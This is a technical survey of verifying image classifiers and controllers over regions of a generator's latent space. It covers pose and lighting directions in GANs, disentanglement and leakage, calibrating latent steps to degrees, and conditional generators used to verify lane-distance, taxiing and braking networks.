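# Disentangled latent directions as specifications for neural network verification

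## What does a certificate over a latent region say?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs (usually infinite) and a property, and tries to prove that the network's output has the property for every input in the set, whereas testing checks only some inputs. Such a proof is called a certificate. Most verification work has been on image classifiers, and the set has usually contained one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel.

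Since about 2020, several groups have tried a different set, consisting of all the images that a second network, a generator, produces from some region of its own input space. A certificate over the region covers only these generated images. If moving through the region turns a face and changes nothing else, the certificate may also show that the classifier copes with turned faces, but that depends on how the generated images relate to the full set of images of turned faces.

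### Why a ball of pixels does not contain a turned face

A classifier f takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the usual specification in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For an image x₀ with correct label c, the classifier must answer c for every image x in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by less than ε. These images form a ball of radius ε around x₀. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the radii in that paper range from 1/255 for shrunken ImageNet photographs to 0.3 for handwritten digits.

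When a face turns a few degrees, the edge of the cheek moves sideways, and a pixel that showed lit skin now shows the dark wall behind it. That pixel changes by most of its range, which is enough to put the turned image outside a ball of radius 8/255. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, make the same point about a turn of 5 degrees, which a person would barely notice.

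Using a bigger ball does not help much. Once ε passes one half, the ball around any image contains a uniform mid-grey rectangle, so no classifier can satisfy the specification for two photographs with different correct labels. Hanspal and Lomuscio observe in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that, well before that point, the ball contains many images that resemble nothing in the real world. *Generate and Verify* (2020) makes the broader criticism that a bound on small perturbations of fixed images gives no information about the kinds of image on which the network is likely to be right.

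A classifier can be verified against some changes without a generator. For brightening a picture or rotating it in the plane, one can write a formula, place it in front of the classifier as an extra layer, and verify over the brightness or the angle. This does not work for a turning head, which brings into view an ear that the original photograph did not show. No formula applied to the original pixels can supply that ear, so it has to come from a model trained on other pictures of heads.

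### Generators

A generator, written G, is a trained network that turns a vector of numbers into an image. The vector is the latent code, z, and the latent space is the set of all such vectors. One common kind comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. They train two networks against each other. G receives random numbers and outputs an image. A discriminator, D, receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

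E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image, z a random code, and E an average. Their comparison is with counterfeiters and police. In the idealised version of the game G ends up reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly and D can do no better than one half. Real training carries no such guarantee, and they warn of a failure in which G sends many different codes to the same image. The objective also has no term for pose or lighting, so no coordinate of z has an assigned meaning.

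The other common kind is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder takes an image and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over latent codes, and its decoder turns a code from that distribution back into an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution, often a normal one. The decoder serves as G. The encoder is useful for verification because it can map a particular photograph to a code. A plain GAN has no encoder, so anyone who wants to start from a particular photograph must train one or search for a code that reproduces the photograph.

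### The theorem

G outputs an image and f takes one as input, so the two can be composed into f(G(z)), which maps a latent code to class scores. A verifier can treat this composition as a single ordinary network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two problem sets of this form. One joins a generator of pictures from a car's camera to a network that estimates the distance of the vehicle ahead, and the other joins a generator of taxiway pictures to the controller that steers an aircraft. The car networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers, and the aircraft networks have four. A pixel specification for an ordinary photograph classifier in the same competition has about 150,000 input numbers.

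Next comes a region B of the latent space. A latent box gives an interval for each chosen coordinate or direction. With a single direction d and a starting code z₀ it is a line segment, the codes z₀ + t·d with t between two limits a and b. The theorem that the verifier proves is then:

*For every z in B, f(G(z)) satisfies P.*

P is the property, most often that the score of class c stays above every other score. Hanspal and Lomuscio argue for proof over testing because the segment contains infinitely many codes, so testing any number of samples can't rule out a failure between two of them.

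A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a tool whose developers claim that it is sound, because the bounds it computes always contain the true outputs, and that it is complete for networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero). According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), exact answers are possible when the network and the constraints are piecewise linear, but people often relax the problem to save time.

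Soundness is essential here. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers, so the software can determine which side of the boundary a very close case falls on.

Interval bound propagation illustrates what a verifier does and needs about the least computation of any sound method. It replaces each input and each computed value in the network with an interval that must contain it. If the inputs to a layer Wx + b have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as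 two ordinary runs of the network.

Take a toy generator with one latent coordinate and two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.3z and x₂ = 0.5 − 0.3z, so that a bright patch slides from one pixel to the other. Let the classifier be right whenever m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is positive. The worked line is:

z ∈ [−1, 1]  →  x₁, x₂ ∈ [0.2, 0.8]  →  m ∈ [−0.4, 0.8].

The lower bound is negative, so the method cannot prove that m is positive, even though x₁ + x₂ is always 1 and m is always 0.2. The intervals include an image with both pixels at 0.2, which this generator never produces. If we cut the range of z into four equal pieces, the same calculation gives m ∈ [0.05, 0.35] on each, and the four proofs together cover the whole segment. Many complete verifiers systematically split the problem in a similar way. An "unknown" from an incomplete verifier may therefore reflect only loose bounds, and it is not evidence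 against the classifier.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, note that any convex set containing images of a face turned left and the same face turned right also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is not a realistic image of the head at any angle. Their verifier avoids this where it can by tracking the latent line segment itself through the network's layers, rather than a convex set around it.

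### The sentence people want to assert

Suppose the proof goes through. What people would like to say next is something like an example from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, in which f decides whether a person is wearing eyeglasses:

*The classifier keeps its answer for this face at every pose up to 30 degrees, all else fixed.*

Pose, like lighting, smile and age, is a factor of variation, which means a property of the pictured scene that can vary. The sentence refers to a face, an angle in degrees, and everything else about the picture staying the same. The theorem is only about the weights of two networks, some intervals of real numbers and an inequality between scores. The verifier doesn't take the name of the direction as an input, so somebody could relabel "pose" as "lighting" in the file, run the program again and get the same valid proof.

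So there are two sets of images to keep apart. The certified set is what the generator produces from the box:

C = {G(z) : z in B}.

The intended set, I, is what a person has in mind when naming the variation. Here, it is this face at every pose up to 30 degrees, with the same light, expression and background. The sentence means that f is right on all of I, but the theorem establishes this only for C. The sentence follows from the theorem if every image in I is also in C, and the theorem does not show whether that is so.

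The two sets can fail to match in two ways. The dangerous case is when C omits an image that belongs to I, because the classifier may get that image wrong even though the theorem is true. When C includes an image outside I, a successful proof covers more than was needed. But if f errs on even one such image, the theorem is false and the proof fails, even though the sentence about pose may be true. Hanspal and Lomuscio call an encoding "incomplete" when it omits intended images and "loose" when it includes unintended ones ("incomplete" here describes the set, not the verifier). They acknowledge that their method fixes neither problem, and they offer measurements of how well a latent set captures the intended variation.

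In an extreme case, a generator might never have learned to turn heads, so moving along the supposed pose direction leaves the image unchanged and C contains a single image. If f is right on that image, the theorem is true and the verifier proves it easily, but the resulting certificate of robustness to pose covers only one frontal portrait. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn of this outcome when a decoder cannot reproduce the variation in question.

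*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a guarantee of this sort is only as good as the network in the specification. As a partial remedy, it notes that a failed verification yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is useful, but a successful proof yields no image to inspect, so intended images that are missing from C go unnoticed unless someone looks for them by other means.

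### The named direction as the link

Bharadhwaj and colleagues first assume a generator that closes the gap. Given a frontal face and an angle, it returns the same face rotated by that angle and otherwise identical. With this generator and a box that covers the right angles, C and I are the same set, so the theorem is the claim about pose. They call the assumption unrealistic and then relax it.

A named latent direction usually takes its place. This is a vector that somebody has found or trained, along which the generated faces appear to turn, and which is therefore called "pose". Not every latent region has such an obvious name. Hanspal and Lomuscio also verify over small balls that extend in all latent dimensions around the code of an image, and they hope at most that such a ball captures the variations that commonly occur in the data. But a segment between the codes of two photographs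 of one object in different poses, or an interval along a single trained dimension, does have an obvious name, and people go on to use it when they state the result.

Naming a latent direction "pose" is a hypothesis about G with two parts, and a verifier run on f(G(z)) checks neither. The first is that the direction covers the intended range of poses. The limits a and b are in latent units, so someone has to establish which values of t correspond to 30 degrees and that all the poses in between occur. The second is that the direction is disentangled, meaning that it changes one factor and leaves the others fixed. Along an entangled "pose" direction, which changes several factors, the faces might start to smile as they turn, even though the sentence was about a face that does not smile.

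A guarantee about real photographs also assumes that the latent code reproduces the photograph and that the generated images are realistic and correctly labelled. Even if these assumptions hold, a single latent direction can still both turn the head and open the mouth. A proof along that direction is as valid as any other, but it covers the two changes together.

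## How is a direction for pose or lighting found in a trained generator?

The training objective of a GAN contains no term for pose or lighting, so researchers have to find directions for them after training. Some methods generate many images, label each with an estimated pose, and work out how the latent codes of left-facing heads differ from those of right-facing heads. Others work without labels by finding the directions that change the generator's internal values most, and a person then looks at the resulting images and names what changed. The result also depends on which latent space they search, because StyleGAN, the face generator in most of this work, has several.

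### The spaces Z, W and S

In earlier GANs the code usually enters at the first layer only. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed StyleGAN differently. A code z of 512 numbers first passes through a mapping network M, whose eight layers turn it into another vector of 512 numbers, w. The image starts from a small array of constants, the same for every picture, and 18 further layers build it up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Each of these layers works on a stack of grids called channels, and w controls all of them. A learned matrix and offset turn w into a scale s and a shift b for each channel x, which then becomes

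s · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b.

These scales and shifts are the "styles". StyleGAN2, the successor, has a single style number per channel, and Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, treat the whole list of them as a latent space of its own. So there are three spaces. Z contains the input codes, W contains the vectors w, and S contains the channel styles. Z and W have 512 dimensions each, while S has 9,088 in a StyleGAN2 that produces images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. (Some methods also use a space called W+, which allows a different w at each layer and helps to reproduce real photographs.)

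Karras and colleagues explain the need for W with a training set that lacks one combination of features, such as long-haired men. Codes in Z come from a fixed distribution without gaps, and G has to turn every code into an image that could pass for a training image. Z therefore has no room for the missing combination. Codes for the other combinations fill the space where it would have been, which bends the lines along which only hair length changes. W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap for the missing combination and straighten those lines.

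They test this by measuring how well a flat boundary in each space separates the codes for 40 attributes. Lower scores are better, and 1 would be perfect. A generator of the older design scores 10.78 in Z, and the full StyleGAN scores 3.79 in W. Adding a mapping network to the older generator gave it a score of 6.52 in W but worsened its Z score to 170.29. Flat boundaries therefore separate the attributes better in W than in Z, though the separation is still some way from perfect.

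Because M is nonlinear, it maps a box in Z to a curved region in W. For example, a mapping with one input and two outputs, w₁ = z and w₂ = max(0, z), sends the interval from z = −1 to z = 1 to a path that runs from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then turns towards (1, 1). The straight segment between the same endpoints passes through (0, 0.5), which this mapping never produces. A certificate over the interval in Z therefore covers the images along the bent path, while one over the straight segment in W covers a different set of images that begins and ends with the same two faces.

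The map from W to S is a matrix and an offset, so straight segments stay straight. But a box in W becomes a slanted block in S, because each coordinate of w affects many channels. The set of styles that W can produce has at most 512 dimensions, while S has 9,088, so changing a single channel will usually give a combination of styles that no w produces. Wu and colleagues nevertheless find that single channels often make cleaner controls than directions in W.

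Straight segments can also leave the region that training covered. Karras and colleagues point out that W may contain codes that M never outputs, even between two codes that it does output, and that the generator may render these badly. In Z, they interpolate along an arc. Random codes with 512 normally distributed coordinates nearly all have a length of about 22.6, but the midpoint of a straight segment between two of them has a length of only about 16, which random sampling almost never produces. This matters much more for certificates over a segment between the codes of two photographs than for certificates over a short step from one code, since moving 3 units at right angles to a code changes its length only from 22.6 to 22.8.

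StyleGAN also takes random noise as input, and a certificate needs to account for it. Each layer adds this noise to its channels, which changes the placement of individual hairs but not pose or identity. A verifier has to either fix the noise, in which case the certificate holds only for that noise, or treat it as a large number of extra inputs.

### Labelling images and fitting a boundary

InterFaceGAN is a method that uses labels to find directions. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and a longer study, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), adds more measurements. Both papers apply the method to StyleGAN and to PGGAN, an older generator in which the code enters only at the first layer. The method needs an attribute network, a separate trained network that estimates a factor, such as pose or smile,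 from an image.

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate an image from each.
2. Run the attribute network on every image. Theirs scores smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and locates five points on the face (eyes, nose, corners of the mouth). From these points they compute yaw, the angle by which the head turns left or right.
3. For each factor, keep the 10,000 images with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The attribute network makes mistakes on ambiguous images, such as middle-aged faces when the factor is age, and this step discards most of them.
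4. Take 70% of the kept codes and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary with the high-scoring codes on one side and the low-scoring codes on the other.
5. Take the vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary. This is the normal, n, and it is the direction for the factor.

Replacing a face's code z with z + t·n edits the face. When n is the pose direction, a positive t turns the head to the right. The generated heads turn gradually as t grows, even though the boundary separates only two classes, left and right.

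On the 6,000 codes held back for each factor, which are the easy cases, the flat boundaries for PGGAN agree with the attribute network at least 95.6% of the time, and 100% of the time for pose. On the 480,000 codes left out at step 3, agreement falls to 90.3% for pose, 84.2% for gender, 80.1% for eyeglasses, 78.5% for smile and 75.3% for age. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the attribute network, whose scores serve as the labels. Pose has the highest agreement, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify it.

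Other researchers find directions from labels in different ways. Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *IntroVAC*, train a linear classifier together with a VAE. The direction comes directly from the classifier's weights, and the encoder supplies a starting code for a real photograph. *IntroVAC* offers no guarantee that other features stay fixed along the direction, but reports that these features mostly did in its experiments. Wu and colleagues need far fewer labels. They compare the styles of 10 to 30 images that show an attribute, such as grey hair, with the average over all generated images, then pick the channels in which the examples differ from the average by a large and consistent amount.

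### Subtracting a second attribute

Shen and colleagues model the score of an attribute as λ(n·z), where n·z is the distance from the boundary and λ is a positive constant. Under this model, a step t along the direction n₁ changes the score of a second attribute, whose direction is n₂, by λ₂t(n₁·n₂). The second score stays fixed only if n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is zero, which means the directions are at right angles.

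In PGGAN, the cosines between the pose direction and the directions for the four other attributes are all close to zero, from −0.06 to −0.04. The cosine is 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. The attribute scores of the generated images show similar correlations (0.42, 0.35 and 0.47, in the same order), and in the longer study Shen and colleagues found very similar ones in the celebrity photographs used to train PGGAN. In those photographs, older men are more likely to wear glasses. The generator reproduces this pattern, which also appears in the angles between the directions.

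Their remedy, which they call conditional manipulation, replaces n₁ by

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

This removes from n₁ the part that points along n₂. For example, in two dimensions, let the age direction be n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the eyeglasses direction be n₂ = (1, 0), and set both constants λ to 1. In the linear model, a step of 2 along n₁ raises the age score by 2 and the eyeglasses score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The conditional direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which we rescale to length 1 to get (0, 1). A step of 2 along (0, 1) raises the age score by only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 but leaves the eyeglasses score unchanged.

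In PGGAN, this subtraction visibly helps. Faces that used to become male as they aged now keep their apparent gender, and glasses can be added without making the face look older. But the subtraction only handles attributes that someone has thought of and has a network to score. In one example, adding glasses with age and gender protected makes the hair blend into the background. Shen and colleagues suggest that a background predictor might prevent this.

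The subtraction has a more serious limitation in StyleGAN's W space. Nearly all the directions there are already at right angles to each other, so it changes almost nothing, yet faces still acquire glasses as the latent code moves along the age direction. Shen and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned ageing and glasses as one combined style, whose direction is at right angles to the direction for glasses alone. A cosine of zero between two directions is therefore poor evidence that they are disentangled, and checking requires looking at the images.

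### What changes when the code moves

Re-scoring does this with numbers. Shen and colleagues take 2,000 generated faces, move each code along one direction, run the attribute network again, and record the average change in every score. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, give these results for PGGAN:

| Direction followed | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses | Smile |
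|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Smile | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Gender | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Eyeglasses | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Leakage is the unwanted change in other factors caused by a step along a direction named after one factor. The pose and smile directions leak little, but the eyeglasses direction raises the gender score (towards male) by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24. The two scores may not be on comparable scales, but a certificate along that direction would be hard to defend as a certificate about glasses.

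The table covers only five attributes, so it misses many other changes. In StyleGAN, for example, a long move along the pose direction in Z also changes the person's skin colour. Shen and colleagues check identity separately, using a face recognition network that gives a distance between 0 and 1 for the faces before and after the move. For pose, the distance is 0.48 in PGGAN and 0.46 in StyleGAN's W, compared with 0.24 and 0.21 for smile. These distances seem to weaken any claim about "this face" at every pose, although part of the distance is presumably there because face recognition has trouble with large turns. Moving the code for only StyleGAN's first two layers keeps most of the turn (a pose change of 0.42 instead of 0.51) and lowers the identity distance to 0.39.

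### Directions that a person names afterwards

This method is harder to apply to lighting, because suitable attribute networks are harder to find. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without them. It samples many codes z, computes w for each, and applies principal component analysis. This finds the direction in which the codes w spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they spread out most, and so on. A person then moves a slider for each component, watches how the image changes, and names the component.

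In every generator Härkönen and colleagues examined, roughly the first 20 components contain the large changes of viewpoint and shape. But these components often mix factors. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component changes apparent gender as it turns the head, and another combines lighting with age and hairstyle. Härkönen and colleagues reduce the mixing by applying each component to only some of the layers. The second component gives a fairly pure rotation when applied to the first three layers, and the lighting component loses most of its effect on age and hairstyle when applied to later ones. The layers then no longer share one w, so a latent segment along the restricted direction lies in W+. Some factors remain mixed even with this restriction. Rotating a dog often opens its mouth, and making a car sportier tends to put it on an open road.

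Principal components are directions of large spread, which need not correspond to one factor that people can name. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got better separation with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent coordinates.

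Shen and Zhou's method, SeFa, needs no samples. The first step of a generator usually computes Az + b, where A is a matrix of trained weights. Moving the code z by t·n adds t·An to the result, whatever the value of z. SeFa finds the directions n of length 1 that make An as long as possible, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if A multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, AᵀA has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and SeFa ranks the first coordinate first. For StyleGAN, the matrices that produce the styles take the place of A, from either all the layers or only some. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace analyses the codes.

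Along SeFa's pose direction in PGGAN the pose score changes by 0.51, almost the same as with InterFaceGAN, and the changes in gender and age are −0.11 and −0.07. SeFa also found a brightness direction, for which Shen and Zhou had no attribute network. It did not find eyeglasses, which alter too little of the image to count as a large variation. Their table has rows for both gender and eyeglasses, but the entries are the same, because a single direction has to serve for both. Along it the gender score rises by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the eyeglasses score by 0.09. Somebody who looked at a few of these images could call the direction "gender", "age" or "glasses", and whichever name they chose would end up in the description of the certificate. (Other unsupervised methods work from the derivatives of G, and some of these aim at a guarantee that only one factor changes.)

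### Diffusion and flow models

Many newer image generators are diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a denoising network on it repeatedly, while a flow model follows a learned velocity from noise to picture in a similar series of steps. The starting noise is the same size as the picture or a compressed version of it. Someone looking for a pose direction must therefore choose whether to change the starting noise, the values inside the network or the text prompt, and at which steps to do it. These choices don't arise with a GAN.

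The repeated steps also make verification harder, because the composition f(G(z)) contains one copy of the network for each step, and any looseness in the bounds after one copy carries over into the next. Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their certified training for VAEs, GANs and their variants, which produce an image in a single pass.

### From a direction to a range of degrees

The latent segment along the direction n consists of the codes z₀ + t·n for t between two limits, which someone still has to match to angles in degrees.

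To set the limits on t, one can generate images at several values of t, measure the yaw in each with an attribute network, and pick the values where the yaw reaches the angles in the claim. InterFaceGAN's attribute network already provides a yaw, although Shen and colleagues use it only to sort faces into left and right. Mean brightness is easier to measure, since it comes straight from the pixel values, but it also rises when the background turns white or the skin becomes paler. Estimating the direction of the light on a face would again need a trained network.

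The conversion is different for every face. Faces start at different poses, so the same step takes them to different final angles, and they can also turn at different rates. SeFa's formula shows that a step has the same effect on the first layer's output for every z, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect on the final image depends on the face. For example, a direction that Härkönen and colleagues named "Wrinkles" ages adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's.

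Suppose face A looks straight ahead at t = 0 and turns 10 degrees per unit of t, while face B starts at 4 degrees and turns 6 degrees per unit. At t = 3, A is at 30 degrees and B is at 22. If someone calibrates on A and then certifies a classifier for B from t = 0 to t = 3, they will report coverage up to 30 degrees, but the certified set contains no image of B turned more than 22 degrees.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They state the specification in degrees, with an encoder that reads the angle of the face from the image. In the version they train, one latent coordinate stands in for the angle, and each proof covers an interval of radius ε around that coordinate's value for one training image. To give users a single range, they average the lower ends of these intervals and subtract a standard deviation, then average the upper ends and add a standard deviation.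 A user encodes a new photograph and checks whether its coordinate falls inside that range. This is a sensible screening rule, but it doesn't prove anything about the new photograph, because the photograph's other coordinates differ from those of the training images. The rule also doesn't convert the range back into degrees.

Calibrating each starting face separately is safer, and it also helps with the poses in between. G and the attribute network are normally continuous functions, so if the measured yaw is 0 degrees at one end of the segment and 30 at the other, it takes every value between them along the segment. The true yaw may differ, because the attribute network can be wrong. If its error is never more than 3 degrees, one can extend the segment until the measured yaw is 33 degrees, which ensures that the true yaw reaches 30, though this makes the proof harder.

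The segment can extend only so far. For random codes in Z, n·z falls outside the range −5 to 5 less than once in a million draws, and Shen and colleagues found that faces moved past about that distance no longer look like the same person. PGGAN's training set had few extreme poses, yet the generator produces plausible profile views when codes are moved along the pose direction. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator has learned something general about heads. A certificate that covers these profiles also calls for caution, because the training set has few photographs to compare them with.

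## What changes when the factor is an explicit input to the generator?

A conditional generator takes as inputs the value c of a chosen factor, such as pose angle, and a code z for everything else in the picture, so nobody has to search for a pose direction or convert latent units into degrees. It learns from images labelled with c. The verifier's input box combines an interval for c, in metres or degrees, with a range for z, so "0 to 30 degrees" can go straight into the specification.

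### How training ties the image to its label

In a conditional GAN, the discriminator D receives each image together with its label. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, train G to lower

E[log(1 − D(G(z, c), c))].

If the generator G produces a sharp picture of a head turned left for the label "30 degrees right", the discriminator D can learn to reject the pair because it doesn't look like the real ones, and G then has to produce something else. But the loss doesn't measure the angle, so G follows the label c only as closely as D can detect a mismatch.

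Another way to train a decoder is to give it the label of a training image and penalise the difference between its output and that image. If the label does not determine the whole image, a conditional VAE also gives the decoder a code z, which an encoder computes from the image and its label.

Knowing c also allows a stronger kind of theorem. Let f be a network that estimates c from an image. A verifier can try to prove that

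*for every c between c₁ and c₂ and every z in the chosen range, |f(G(c, z)) − c| < ε.*

The correct pose changes from one image to the next. Requiring the same answer everywhere along a direction found after training is easy, but requiring the correct pose at each point would need a separate source for the true pose.

### Estimating the distance to a lane marking

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) proved a theorem of this form in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*. Their f takes an image from a camera on the front of a car and estimates the distance d to a lane marking. In their first experiment, the generator's only inputs are d and the yaw angle θ between the car and the marking, so there is no z.

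The data are 10,000 labelled pictures from AirSim, a driving simulator, cropped, converted to black and white, and shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Both the generator and f are very small. The generator has two hidden layers of 64 units, and f has one.

The region covers positions from 0.37 to 3 metres left of the marking and yaw angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians. (The paper's results section describes a slightly larger region.) The paper divides the region into a 20 × 20 grid, so each cell is about 13 cm by 0.6 degrees, and requires an error below 0.25 m throughout each cell. The verifier is dReal, a general solver for formulas over real numbers that uses interval bounds and splitting, down to a preset precision.

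It proved the property for 218 of the 400 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The counterexamples lie close to the marking at negative yaw and near 3 metres at positive yaw. Each is a distance and an angle, which a program can use directly, whereas a failure at a point in an ordinary GAN's latent space is hard to interpret until someone looks at the image. The run took about 208 hours, with up to five cells processed in parallel.

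The second experiment added a factor that c does not describe. On average, half of the training images received a diagonal mask that left a gap of varying width in the line. A conditional VAE learned to represent this gap with a single number z. The region covered a narrower range of distances (from 1 m to 0.75 m left of the marking), the tolerance was looser at 0.5 m, and the range of z, from −0.1 to 0.1, was split in half. Of the 242 cells, dReal proved 89, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided. These proportions aren't directly comparable with those of the first experiment because f, the region and the tolerance all changed.

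### Steering an aircraft along a runway

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next image it receives. Katz and colleagues had to account for this when they verified a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its right wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and a fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

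The generator takes the aircraft's position p, its heading θ and a two-number latent vector z. The training data are 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, at positions up to 11 m and headings up to 30 degrees either side of the centre line. Each picture was processed into an 8 × 16 greyscale image. A convolutional GAN was trained first. A simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, was then trained to imitate the GAN's images, because most verifiers needed a simpler network.

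The proof works on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree:

1. For each cell, find the lowest and highest steering angle that the controller can choose for any state in the cell and any z in the range. Katz and colleagues used a modified version of a bounding method called DeepZ and split the inputs until the bounds were within 0.0001 of the true extremes.
2. Put those extremes into the equations of motion to get a rectangle that contains every possible next state.
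3. Mark every cell that this rectangle touches as a possible successor.
4. Follow the successors from cell to cell.

If no chain of successors leaves the runway, the starting cell is safe. The proof covers every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The unproven cells are near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. These cells may still be safe, because a chain can enter a cell on one side and leave from the other even if no single trajectory does both. Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably does leave the runway from these states, but they report no counterexample.

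They also proved that, from any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft ends up in a small region near the centre line and stays there. They report that this takes 16 seconds. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give 22 seconds for the same method. They cut the final region from 661 cells to 240 by analysing two time steps together, which took nearly 4,000 hours of computation. Verifiers can now easily answer single-step questions about this network. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems built on it, with 59 proofs and one refutation. These problems only involve checking whether the output stays close to a linear formula.

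Cai and colleagues added a harder system, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its generator takes the distance to the vehicle and a z of four numbers, and the grid divides distance and speed into 10,000 cells. For the greyscale version, they found crashes from 3,463 cells by simulation, proved 2,669 safe and could not settle the other 3,868. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since settled every cell for the same generator, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. They proved 6,536 safe and found a crash from 3,464. Much of the gain came from also working backwards from the crash states.

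### Does the image match its label?

Suppose that at c = 2.0 m the lane-marking generator produces the picture a real camera would take at 2.3 m. A perfect estimator outputs 2.3 m, which is outside the 0.25 m tolerance, so the verifier returns a counterexample. An estimator that wrongly reads 2.3 m as 2.0 m passes. The theorem uses the label as the true value, so an error in the generator can make a good network fail or a bad one pass. The second case is more plausible than it sounds because Serrano and colleagues trained the generator and the estimator on the same images.

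The car-camera problem set in the verification competition tests whether the distance read from a generated picture matches the distance label given to the generator. It has been in the competition since at least *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). The generator is a conditional GAN, and the GAN's own discriminator reads the distance through an extra output. Each problem gives small intervals for the distance label and the four numbers of z. The task is to determine whether the distance read from the picture always stays within a slightly wider interval with the same centre as the label's interval.

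In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, the two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and refuting twelve. In each refuted problem, some label and code produce a picture whose distance reading falls outside the permitted interval. Twelve of 21 is not a failure rate for conditional generators, because somebody chose the intervals, and either the generator or the distance reader may be at fault in each case. The eight proofs don't establish that the pictures show the right distance either, because the generator and the discriminator were trained together and could agree on 20 m for a picture that a person would place at 25 m. Still, the refutations make it hard to assume that a picture matches its label.

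The evidence is better for the taxiing generator. Katz and colleagues ran the control network on real and generated images with the same labels and found similar errors in its estimates, though this check relies on the network under test. They also used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. In the worst case, the angle of the runway's edge line shifted slightly, at a state near the limits of the training data. This is a small mismatch between image and label, and it would matter most near the limits of the region.

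The braking generators are much less faithful to the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator frames using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The simplified taxiing generator scores 0.849, while the greyscale braking generator scores 0.449 and the colour one 0.489. Akinwande and colleagues say that the two braking generators reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. Part of the shortfall may come from the test, which sets z to the centre of its range regardless of the conditions in the frame. The training data are unpublished, so the test frames may also differ from them. Even so, a complete proof over images with a similarity below 0.5 is weak evidence about behaviour on images from the simulator's camera, let alone a real one.

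### Properties that change with the label

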